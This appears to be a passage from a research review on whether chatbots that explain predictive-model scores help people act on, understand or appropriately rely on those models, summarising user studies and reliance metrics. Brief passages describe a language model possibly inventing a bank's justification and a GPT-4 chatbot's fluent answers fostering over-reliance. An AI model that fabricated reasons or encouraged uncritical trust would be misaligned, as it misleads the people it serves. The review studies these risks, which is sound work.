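$$\mathrm{RV}(e) = 1 \iff \text{there is a } y \text{ with } y_{F \setminus \Delta} = x_{F \setminus \Delta} \text{ and } D(y) = \text{allow}$$

Here *x* is the application, *e* is the explanation, *F* is the set of all features and *D* is the decision. *Δ* contains the features that the explanation cites, except those that define what the person is applying for. RV is 1 if some change to the features in *Δ*, with everything else held constant, would reverse the decision, and 0 otherwise. The family's explanation cites only assets, and no change to assets alone would reverse the decision, so RV is 0. If it also cited the home, RV would be 1. In general, an explanation has to cite at least one feature from every independent reason for the refusal to get an RV of 1.

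Larger and newer language models did much better when a refusal had several reasons:

| Language models | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| 5 leading commercial models | 92 to 99% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44 to 97% |
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23 to 70% |

With four or more independent reasons, the average for the commercial models fell to 84%.

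An explanation passes if some change to the features it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't say which change. Arunkumar V therefore also applied the advice exactly as written. When three of the smaller models were instructed to tell the person exactly what would need to change, 25 to 34% of their explanations passed, but the advice reversed the refusal in only 17 to 21% of cases. When 13 models, two of them commercial, wrote directly to the applicant with no length limit, their advice worked in 8 to 56% of cases.

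These results also bear on the judge in Bhattacharya and colleagues' guidelines. When Arunkumar V asked three language models whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings barely differed between advice that could work and advice that couldn't. Asking whether acting on the explanation would work separated the two much better when the judge was a strong model. Given one explanation that passed and one that failed, GPT-6 Luna would rate the passing one higher about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for Qwen3.8-27B and 50% for guessing. A developer who adds a judge therefore has to choose the question carefully and test the judge on cases with known answers.

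The most effective remedy was to compute every reason for the refusal from the rules and put them all in the prompt. The three smaller models then passed 95% of the time on average. Asking a language model to name every rule that caused the refusal also helped, but less.

Sometimes an applicant can do nothing to reverse a refusal. Among refusals with several reasons, this was true of 45% for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing, assuming applicants can't change facts such as their citizenship. These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they aren't rates among real applicants. But a chatbot that gives advice must be able to tell someone that nothing they do will change the result, and Arunkumar V didn't test whether language models do this.

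### Does anyone take the step?

No published study appears to have followed people after a chatbot explained a predictive model's score, to see whether they acted on it.

One study of written feedback even asked people what they would do. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used language models to write advice based on explanations of a model that predicts whether students will pass an online course. They told 114 university students that the explanations were about their own performance. The students preferred the advice to the standard explanations 89.5% of the time.

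The students also chose an action for the following week, most often studying more regularly or attempting more problems, according to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes this study. The researchers then simulated the effect of these choices by applying them to recorded student behaviour. The most successful type of explanation gave an average simulated improvement of 28.2%. No student actually studied differently, so the figure shows what might happen if students did exactly what they had chosen.

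There is better evidence that health chatbots in general can change behaviour. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes a 2023 meta-analysis of 19 trials with 3,567 people, in which chatbots improved physical activity, diet and sleep by 0.28 to 0.59 standard deviations. This means the average person with a chatbot did better than roughly 61 to 72% of people without one. Another review found that relatively few of its 50 studies measured blood pressure, cholesterol or heart disease itself.

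These results make it plausible that a chatbot could help the heart patient quit. But the trials tested many kinds of health chatbots, not chatbots that explain a model's score, so we can't tell from them whether explaining the score would add anything to ordinary coaching.

### Contesting the decision

Advice on improving a score supports only some of the things people do with explanations. A person who gets a bad score may want to challenge it instead of trying to improve it. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed 14 people in education and medicine and listed 60 actions that the interviewees took using 12 kinds of information.

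The filters that Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend should therefore apply only to advice. If the filters also removed the blood-pressure medicine from the explanation of the score, the patient would lose a reason to object.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether standard explanations would help a bank customer contest a refused loan under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Nine experts completed a questionnaire as the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other showing what would reverse it.

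| Explanation | Experts | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Rules | 4 | No or undecided | Opinions varied |

The experts found the SHAP charts confusing, and several doubted that an average customer would understand them. One thought customers could still contest a decision, because the chart would at least show them where to ask further questions. Another thought customers would like counterfactuals, because these would show them how to improve their chances, but saw no way to use counterfactuals to assess discrimination.

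SHAP can show that a feature lowered an applicant's score, but not whether the bank had good or lawful grounds for using it, and better wording wouldn't fix that. Some experts wanted the bank to justify using such features. A chatbot could pass on a justification the bank had written, but if the language model made one up, it would give the customer a false account of the bank's reasons.

The study is small, and State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. Most of the experts were academics, and none tried a chatbot. But they wanted text alongside the charts, and State and colleagues suggest that layered or conversational explanations may help.

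EU law already gives people some rights over automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, for example when a contract requires one, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Only the regulation's preamble mentions an explanation, so lawyers long disagreed about whether people had a right to one. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on the €10 phone contract strengthened that right by basing it on Article 15, which entitles people to information about how such decisions are made.

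Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds an explicit right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, although the Act's rules for those systems are still being phased in. None of these provisions entitles a person to advice on how to get a better result.

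## Do non-experts understand the model better after a conversation?

After ten minutes with the chatbot, the heart patient may feel that the risk model makes sense. A researcher could test this understanding by describing the patient's sister, who is 50, doesn't smoke, has a BMI of 36 and exercises 3 hours a week, and asking whether the model would call her high risk. A patient who remembers only that BMI counted most would probably say yes, but the model gives her 45 points, below the high-risk threshold of 50.

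Felt understanding is how well people think they understand a model, and researchers measure it with ratings. Tested understanding is what people can do with their knowledge, such as predicting the model's output for a new case. The illusion of explanatory depth is psychologists' term for people's belief that they understand something better than they do. A fluent chatbot could plausibly strengthen this illusion.

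Ratings of understanding and test scores can even favor different explanations. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants found a description of how the whole algorithm worked easier to understand than Shapley values, but did better on the test with Shapley values. Researchers who collect only ratings can therefore report a benefit that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

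Participants in the TalkToModel and SimXAI studies could look up answers in the chatbot during the test, so their scores don't show whether they could have judged the sister's case after closing it.

Four experiments went further and tested what people could do after the explanation had ended.

### Human experts in the role of the chatbot

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested how much a conversation could help before anyone built a chatbot. The participants were 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. Half typed questions to what they believed was an AI system, but human experts wrote the answers. The other half studied the same page of explanations alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

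The predictive models were three neural networks that identify what is in a photo, with accuracies of 84%, 72% and 57%. Participants saw five photos that all three networks had labelled identically, along with pictures showing which parts of each photo each network had relied on. They had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new photos. For a photo of a Siamese cat, the best network had relied on the cat's head and body, while another had relied partly on the background. Because the labels were the same, participants could compare the networks only by their explanations. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

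Each participant saw explanations from either LIME or Grad-CAM, a method that uses a heat map to show the influential parts of a photo. Participants took the same test before and after the conversation or reading.

| Group | Right choices, before → after | Felt understanding (1 to 7), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38 → 53% | 4.0 → 5.3 |
| LIME, reading | 37 → 40% | 4.6 → 4.6 |
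| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82 → 92% | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81 → 79% | 4.1 → 4.4 |

With both Grad-CAM and LIME, people who had a conversation improved by 12 percentage points more than people who read, which is a little over half a question out of five. People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor measure of how well they chose. At the start, people who saw Grad-CAM chose correctly more than twice as often as people who saw LIME, yet both groups rated their understanding at about 4 out of 7.

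The transcripts suggest why talking helped. Participants asked 397 questions, and only 16 were about how to read the picture. Most were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or what an explanation method does. Several people thought a heat map showed real heat, and one asked, "if these are pictures, how do they figure out the heat". Others thought LIME was the network that had labelled the photo, like the participant in Barbu and colleagues' study who named Gemini as the heart-disease model. Zhang, Yang and Li write that they often couldn't have anticipated what people would ask. An expert in a chat can correct misunderstandings that the writer of a printed explanation never thought of.

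The experiment's main weakness is that it used human experts, so it shows only what a very good chatbot might achieve. The comparison also favored conversation, because the experts could explain anything while the readers got no new information in their 15 minutes. Giving the readers a page that answered the most common questions might have made the difference much smaller.

The test is also limited because the researchers picked photos for which the better network had the more sensible-looking explanation. A participant could do well just by learning to choose the network that relies on several distinctive parts of the animal, and still be unable to predict any network's output for a new photo.

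### Clicking on questions instead of reading a report

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well two groups with access to the same information could predict a model's output. The model used facts such as age, occupation and investment results to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. They could ask which attributes mattered most, what would have to change to switch the prediction, or how changing a single attribute would affect it. The other group got all the answers at once in a report. The system used no language model and participants couldn't type their own questions, so there was no risk of it misinterpreting them.

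All participants first predicted the income of several people from intuition alone. In the learning phase, they made a prediction for a case, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and then predicted the result for a slightly changed version of the case. In the final test, they predicted the model's output for the people from the first step, without seeing any explanations.

The two groups started out about equal, but the dialogue group did better in the final test (p = .004). Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The groups didn't differ clearly in confidence or in how well they felt they understood the model, so self-ratings alone would have missed the dialogue group's advantage.

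The groups also did about equally well during the learning phase, when they had just seen an explanation. The advantage appeared only later, which could mean that people better remember answers they asked for. But only one of several measures showed a difference, which could be a reason for caution.

Mindlin and colleagues then compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who had improved most with the 15 who had improved least. The best learners asked more questions, especially about what would happen if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. They typically started with the most important attributes and then moved to individual ones, while the weakest learners more often went straight to individual attributes and stopped sooner. For the heart patient, the better order would be to ask first which attributes matter most, and then how a different BMI or more exercise would change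 the score.

Both sets of learners rated the single-attribute answers as the least useful kind, so a designer who relied on those ratings might remove the questions that the best learners used most. But this comparison covers only 30 people and can't show that the questions caused the learning. People who are keen to understand a model probably ask more about it and also try harder in the test.

The experiment's biggest weakness is the number of people it left out. The analysis includes 107 of the 200 recruits, 53 in the dialogue group and 54 in the report group. Mindlin and colleagues removed people who didn't finish, failed the attention checks or rushed. They also removed anyone who justified a final prediction with "work-life balance", a random attribute they had added to catch careless participants. But this rule also excludes people who paid attention and misunderstood the model, and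 a study of understanding should include them. If the two formats lost different kinds of people, the remaining groups may not be comparable, despite their similar sizes.

The task was also easier to learn than many real ones. The researchers first tested a diabetes model with only numeric inputs in a trial run with 80 computer science students, who struggled to remember the thresholds. The researchers then switched to the income data because most of its attributes are categories. The heart-risk model, which assigns points per year of age and per unit of BMI, is more like the diabetes model.

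### A chatbot trained to explain

Neither experiment used a language model. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one called EMCEE, the chatbot they had trained on synthetic conversations about explanations of image classifiers. Participants again had to choose the best of three networks. The researchers divided 60 people into three equal groups. One group talked to EMCEE, another talked to the same language model (LLaVA-1.5) without the extra training, and the third read the explanations for 15 minutes. The next table shows the results averaged over four explanation methods.

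| Group (20 people each) | Right choices, before → after | Felt understanding (1 to 7), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46 → 67% | 3.9 → 5.2 |
| Untrained LLaVA-1.5 | 46 → 54% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Reading | 45 → 47% | 4.2 → 4.1 |

After talking to EMCEE, people got about one more question right out of five on average, while those who talked to the untrained chatbot gained less than half a question. The improvement differed significantly across the three groups (p = .007). The untrained chatbot still raised people's confidence in their own understanding by well over half as much as EMCEE did.

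Answer quality may explain some of the difference. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged about 83% of EMCEE's to be factually correct, compared with 72% of the untrained model's. For questions about the explanation on the screen, they found 83% of EMCEE's answers easy to understand, compared with 63% of the untrained model's. People still learned something from EMCEE, although the annotators judged about one in six of its answers to be incorrect.

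Each of the 12 combinations of explanation method and group had only five people, so one changed answer would move its score by 4 points. The largest gain, from 48% to 80% for EMCEE with SHAP, is eight more right answers out of 25. The experiment also has the same limits as the earlier one: the reading group learned nothing new, the photos were hand-picked, and one general rule was enough to do well. EMCEE can't run the predictive model, so the result gives little evidence about chatbots that answer what-if questions by calling functions.

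### A chatbot against written questions and answers

The readers in both image studies had nobody to answer their questions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave the comparison group written answers to common questions from a pretest. The chatbot group could ask questions of an OpenAI language model that had access to the predictive model through functions. The participants were 42 professionals whose jobs involve making decisions.

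The predictive model used the weather, the season and the time of day to estimate how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature, so people can see each feature's effect in a plot. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, which gave it visible flaws, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Someone who understood the model well could spot such errors and correct for them.

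Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. For each case, they saw the model's prediction and the plots, made their own estimate, and then learned the true number. They could use the chatbot or the written answers during practice. They then estimated rentals for new cases without help or feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to £8 for accuracy. Finally, they answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong.

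| | Chatbot | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bikes | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model alone) |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% right | 47% right | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% right | 31% right | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups were more accurate than the model, with an average error of 99 bikes compared with the model's 121. Chance could easily explain all the differences between the groups.

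People can beat the model without understanding it. Anyone who has cycled into a strong wind knows that the model's prediction for windy days is too high, even without looking at its plots. The multiple-choice questions are a better measure of understanding because the right answers depend on what this particular model does. People did better than guessing on these questions but got half or more of them wrong.

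The main weakness is that participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the study but made little use of the help, which limited how much they could learn from it. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to prompt many questions, or that the plots already explained enough. Every participant had some form of help, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot or the written answers improved on the plots and feedback alone. The researchers plan a larger study with a group that gets no help, and another with a model whose workings are hidden.

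They also write that they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result, because the differences were so small. That seems too confident, since their figures are compatible with the chatbot lowering the average error by about 10 bikes compared with the written answers, or raising it by about 15. A reduction of 10 would be worth having, given that participants beat the model by only 21, and ruling out a benefit that large would take more participants.

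### Why some conversations help

Conversation helped when human experts gave the answers and when people clicked on fixed questions. The evidence is mixed for language models. EMCEE helped 20 people, but Kruschel and colleagues found no advantage. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who used a GPT-4 chatbot had a poorer idea of which features affected a loan model's predictions than people who used a dashboard.

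Time spent doesn't account for the results well, even though a conversation keeps people occupied with the explanation for longer. Both image studies set the reading time to match the average conversation. The GPT-4 users took 62 minutes, compared with 34 for the dashboard users, and still understood less. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's language layer, participants found more right answers in less time (5.8 minutes instead of 7.4).

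Choosing one's own questions is a better candidate, because it was the main difference between the two groups in the income experiment. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that people think harder when they have to decide what to ask. But people who clicked on questions also read one answer at a time, while report readers got everything at once and may have been overwhelmed. The experiment can't separate these effects. If pacing explains the result, a report that revealed one answer at a time would work as well as a chat.

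Free choice can also be a burden, because an empty text box doesn't show people what they can ask the way a list of buttons does. The heart patient may never think to ask what would happen if only BMI changed, which is the kind of question the best learners asked.

A good explainer could make up for this by checking what the person has understood and adapting to it. Prompting language models to do this doesn't yet seem to work reliably. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had 277 people chat with Llama 3.1 (70B) about a board game, the sleep cycle or black holes. The researchers prompted the model to explain the topic and, for some participants, also to find gaps in their knowledge and adjust its explanations.

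People rated the adaptive version as more interactive and sent it more messages, but they scored about the same on the test (74.6% against 75.1%). Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale with both versions. More people scored very well with the adaptive version, but more also scored poorly, so it may have helped some people and confused others. In 14 conversations, participants signalled that they hadn't understood. The model's next explanations were somewhat simpler on average for sleep and black holes, but harder to read for the board game. The conversations covered general topics and used an older model, so a current chatbot might adapt better.

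Correct answers probably matter as well. The human experts knew their subject, and the buttons returned the output of an explanation method without rewording it. People learned more from EMCEE than from the untrained model, and EMCEE made fewer factual errors. Kruschel and colleagues don't report how often their chatbot was wrong, so wrong answers could be part of the reason it showed no advantage.

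People can still misread a correct answer. Xuan and colleagues tested their revised chatbot, which points out what an explanation can't support, in an online study with 316 people. It made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that the explanations didn't justify. The study tested whether people understood an explanation, which is narrower than understanding the model. But it is the largest of these studies of explanations for predictive models, and it suggests that a chatbot should correct the misunderstanding behind a question as well as answer it, as the human experts could when someone asked about the heat coming off a cat.

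The results may depend as much on what the chatbots were compared with as on the chatbots themselves. Conversation improved understanding more than a page that people had already seen or a report that showed everything at once, but not more than written answers to common questions. In the loan study, even people who used a button-based dialogue, similar to the one that worked for Mindlin and colleagues, grasped the important features no better than people who used a dashboard where they could open one explanation at a time.

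The studies differed in both the chatbot and what it was compared with, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed to the results. For instance, no study has compared human experts with a good set of written answers. If a clinic gives patients only a SHAP chart, it has some reason to expect that letting them ask questions would help them understand the model better. It has much less reason to expect a chatbot to improve their understanding if it already gives them clear answers to the usual questions.

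## Do people become better at judging when to trust the model?

Suppose a health coach with no training in machine learning uses the heart-risk model to decide which clients to send to a doctor. The coach should follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. An explanation could help the coach spot a misleading score, such as the muscular weightlifter's, or it could make the coach more willing to accept whatever the model predicts.

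Trust ratings, such as those that Bhattacharya and colleagues collected from novices, can't separate these two effects.

### Counting good and bad changes of mind

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured reliance by having people decide before and after seeing the model's advice. They counted only the cases in which the first decision differed from the advice, because when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model.

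Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which a person who was right resists wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice}}$$

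Suppose the coach judges ten clients:

| Coach's first answer | Model's advice | Clients | Coach's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | Right for all 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | Switches for 2, so right for 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | Keeps the answer for 1, so right for 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Wrong |

The coach's RAIR is 2/3, or 0.67, and the RSR is 1/2, or 0.50. The coach ends up judging 7 clients correctly, one more than at first. A coach who accepted all the advice would also judge 7 correctly, but with an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so final accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two coaches. A coach who always knew when the model was wrong would score 1 on both measures and judge all 10 clients correctly, including the one whom both coach and model had misjudged at first.

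If RAIR rises while RSR falls, people may simply have become more trusting. Better judgement means at least one of them rises and the other doesn't fall. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this is possible only when the model's errors follow a pattern people can recognise. If the errors are random, the best strategy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model.

Explanations without a chatbot have had mixed effects on these measures. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR stayed about the same (72% and 69%). This is a small improvement in judgement, and the evidence for it is borderline (p = .05).

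Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) got a less favourable result in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. No type of explanation improved reliance on the model when 274 people identified birds in photos. People who saw only the model's answer resisted wrong advice 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those who also saw similar photos from the training data and 73% for those who saw similar photos with the influential parts highlighted.

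Research on the validity of reliance measures in different fields is still limited, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of these measures.

### Ten loan applicants and three chatbots

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, is the most direct test of chatbots. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on eleven facts such as income and credit history. Participants made a first decision, saw a model's advice, and could then change their minds. The advice was correct for seven of the ten applicants.

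One group saw only the advice. The second could also open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if queries. The third got the same explanations from a chatbot with buttons and menus. The fourth used an "evaluative" version of that chatbot, which also compared the explanations with the three features each person had named as reasons for their first decision. The fifth typed questions to a GPT-4 chatbot, which chose the explanation methods and worded the results.

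| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

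All four kinds of explanation made people significantly worse at resisting wrong advice. GPT-4 users also did significantly worse than dashboard users, but users of the two button-based chatbots didn't. So presenting the explanations in a chat made little difference by itself, and the further drop came with free-form conversation with a language model.

Users of the button chatbot had the highest RAIR and were the only group to accept correct advice significantly more often than people who saw the advice alone. But the p-value for the overall test of differences in RAIR (.026) was above the stricter threshold of .0125 that He and colleagues set because they were testing four hypotheses.

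Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .059). A participant who accepted all the advice would have been right 70% of the time, which is better than the average in any group. Over-reliance therefore did these participants little harm. It would do more harm if the model were wrong more often, or if a bank relied on its staff to catch the errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, found a similar pattern with written explanations. They raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The gain therefore isn't evidence that people became better at recognising errors.

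### How far to trust the loan study

In the loan study's tests, no chatbot gave people a significantly better understanding of the system than the dashboard did, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface can improve understanding. The evidence for the abstract's other claim, that the conversational interface can lead to higher trust than the dashboard, is also weak. People with a dashboard or a button-based chatbot found the system more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice, but chatbot users and dashboard users didn't differ significantly.

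The GPT-4 result is exploratory because He and colleagues registered their hypotheses and sample size in advance only for the other four groups, and added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up. If they recruited that group later, its members may have differed from the earlier participants.

RSR is also based on at most three decisions per participant, because the model was wrong about only three applicants. A participant who initially judged one of those three correctly could score only 0 or 1. One who initially misjudged all three had no correct answer to keep, so their RSR would be 0 divided by 0. Casolin and colleagues gave such people a score of 50% in their own study. Scoring them as 0 would make a group look more gullible than it was.

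With about 60 people per group, the difference between 0.57 and 0.11 is still unlikely to be due to chance. But it only shows how people responded to three particular mistakes, and they might have resisted more with other applicants whose explanations looked less convincing.

### Why did people give up correct answers?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, which made people trust the model more than they should have, and that GPT-4's fluent answers strengthened this illusion. As evidence, they report that people who rated their own understanding or the explanations more highly tended to resist wrong advice less, though the correlations were weak (between about −0.14 and −0.30).

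The researchers didn't measure the illusion of understanding directly. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to rate how well they understand something, explain it in detail, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating drops, the first one was too high. Without such a test, the correlations could have other causes, such as a general inclination to trust automated systems. People with that inclination also rated the explanations more highly and resisted wrong advice less.

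People who scored higher on the objective measure of understanding also tended to resist wrong advice less (a correlation of −0.30). The illusion doesn't explain this result well, because the measure doesn't depend on how well people thought they understood. It compared the features they gave as reasons for their decisions with the model's SHAP ranking, so high scorers may have adopted the model's reasons along with its answers.

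Another account is that over-reliance is a choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. If so, explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking much easier. Casolin and colleagues report that five studies supported this account, and that people also engaged with explanations more often when good performance earned them more. The loan task gave people little reason to check, because a correct decision earned 5 pence and a SHAP chart shows which facts the model used but not whether the applicant will repay.

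Fatigue is a simpler possible explanation. Of the five groups, those that spent longer on the study resisted wrong advice less. He and colleagues had paid everyone for an estimated 30 minutes, but the GPT-4 group took 62. Tired people may have accepted the advice just to finish. Five group averages can't establish that fatigue was the cause, because the groups that took longer had also seen more explanations.

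GPT-4 may also have acted as a second adviser. Some participants asked it directly whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated the model's prediction, they could have mistaken its answer for an independent opinion. One of Barbu and colleagues' participants similarly confused the chatbot with the model.

A shorter conversation would help if fatigue was the cause, but not if people mistook the chatbot's answers for a second opinion. In that case, the chatbot would have to make clear that it was only reporting the model's prediction.

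### When the chatbot defends its own answer

A larger body of research looks at chatbots that answer questions without a separate predictive model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how 308 people used such answers. Each participant got eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

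The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of people could answer correctly without help. The wrong answer often sounded more plausible, so when people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. The last column of the table averages the two halves.

| Theta's reply | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' answers that were correct |
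|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree somewhat more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

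Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Clicking was voluntary, so more careful people may have clicked more.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation included a contradiction (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't). For example, one explanation contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, which occurred in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three answers may have been easier to recognize as wrong for other reasons.

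*The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises two other studies with similar results. In one, ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong. In the other, people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions.

These results carry over only partly to a chatbot that explains a predictive model. Theta's explanations gave reasons to believe a fact about the world, not an account of how Theta reached its answer. Users could look up the population of Brazil online, but the heart patient can't look up whether 59 is the right score. Participants also saw one fixed reply to each question instead of having a conversation. They didn't give their own answer before seeing Theta's, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

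### Does the text itself reassure?

If people trust explanations partly because they are present, an empty explanation, which psychologists call placebic, should also gain their trust. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would let someone with a few pages go ahead of them at a photocopier even when the only reason given was that the person had to make copies.

*Quality Without Usefulness*, by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to narratives written from SHAP values. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write narratives about its forecasts for 60 weeks. They ran five experiments to test whether the narratives helped a reader make better judgements, but used the same two language models as the readers instead of people.

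The judges had to do the following:

1. Estimate how far off a forecast was, choosing from four ranges.
2. Do the same with no narrative, the right narrative, or a placebo, which was a narrative about a different week.
3. Predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if its three most influential inputs changed.
4. Study five earlier weeks, with or without narratives, and then estimate the error for a new week that had no narrative.
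5. Decide whether a forecast was reliable. In half of the cases, the researchers had altered the inputs so that winter weeks seemed to follow unusually low use and summer weeks unusually high use.

In the next table, judges had the SHAP values even when they had no narrative.

| Experiment | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
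| 2. Size of the error, with placebo control | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| 3. Effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Learning from earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Normal inputs, judged reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Altered inputs, judged unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The narratives didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the experiments. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, especially in the fourth experiment.

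Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives inflate confidence and that the presence of text matters more than its content, but the evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. In the second experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. The increase with the right narrative was significant, the increase with the placebo narrowly missed significance (p = .051), and the two narratives didn't differ clearly. In the first experiment, most of the rise in confidence came from the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the narrative didn't add significantly to it. In the third and fourth experiments, the narrative had no effect on confidence.

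The clearest result comes from the fifth experiment, where judges with a narrative caught only half as many altered inputs as those without one. They also raised fewer false alarms about normal inputs, so the narratives seem to have made them readier to call any forecast reliable. Judges told altered inputs from normal ones about equally well with and without narratives, as measured by d′ (roughly 1.1 both times), a standard measure that doesn't depend on which answer someone favours. The loan study showed a similar shift towards trust.

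An input error in the heart-risk model shows why this could be dangerous. If a clinic entered the patient's BMI as 3.3 instead of 33, the score would fall from 59 to about zero. The SHAP value for BMI would be −47.4, and a faithful narrative would report that a very low BMI greatly reduces the patient's risk. Every number in the narrative would match the SHAP table, so to catch the error, a reader would have to know that nobody has a BMI of 3.3.

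We don't know whether people would react like these judges. Lukassen and colleagues expect a fluent text to affect people even more, but in Hong and Roth's study, the language models that stood in for volunteers did not predict people's responses well. In a study of human users that Lukassen and colleagues cite, Shymanski, Brue and Sen found that users were as satisfied with placebic explanations as with ones they could act on.

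### What might reduce over-reliance?

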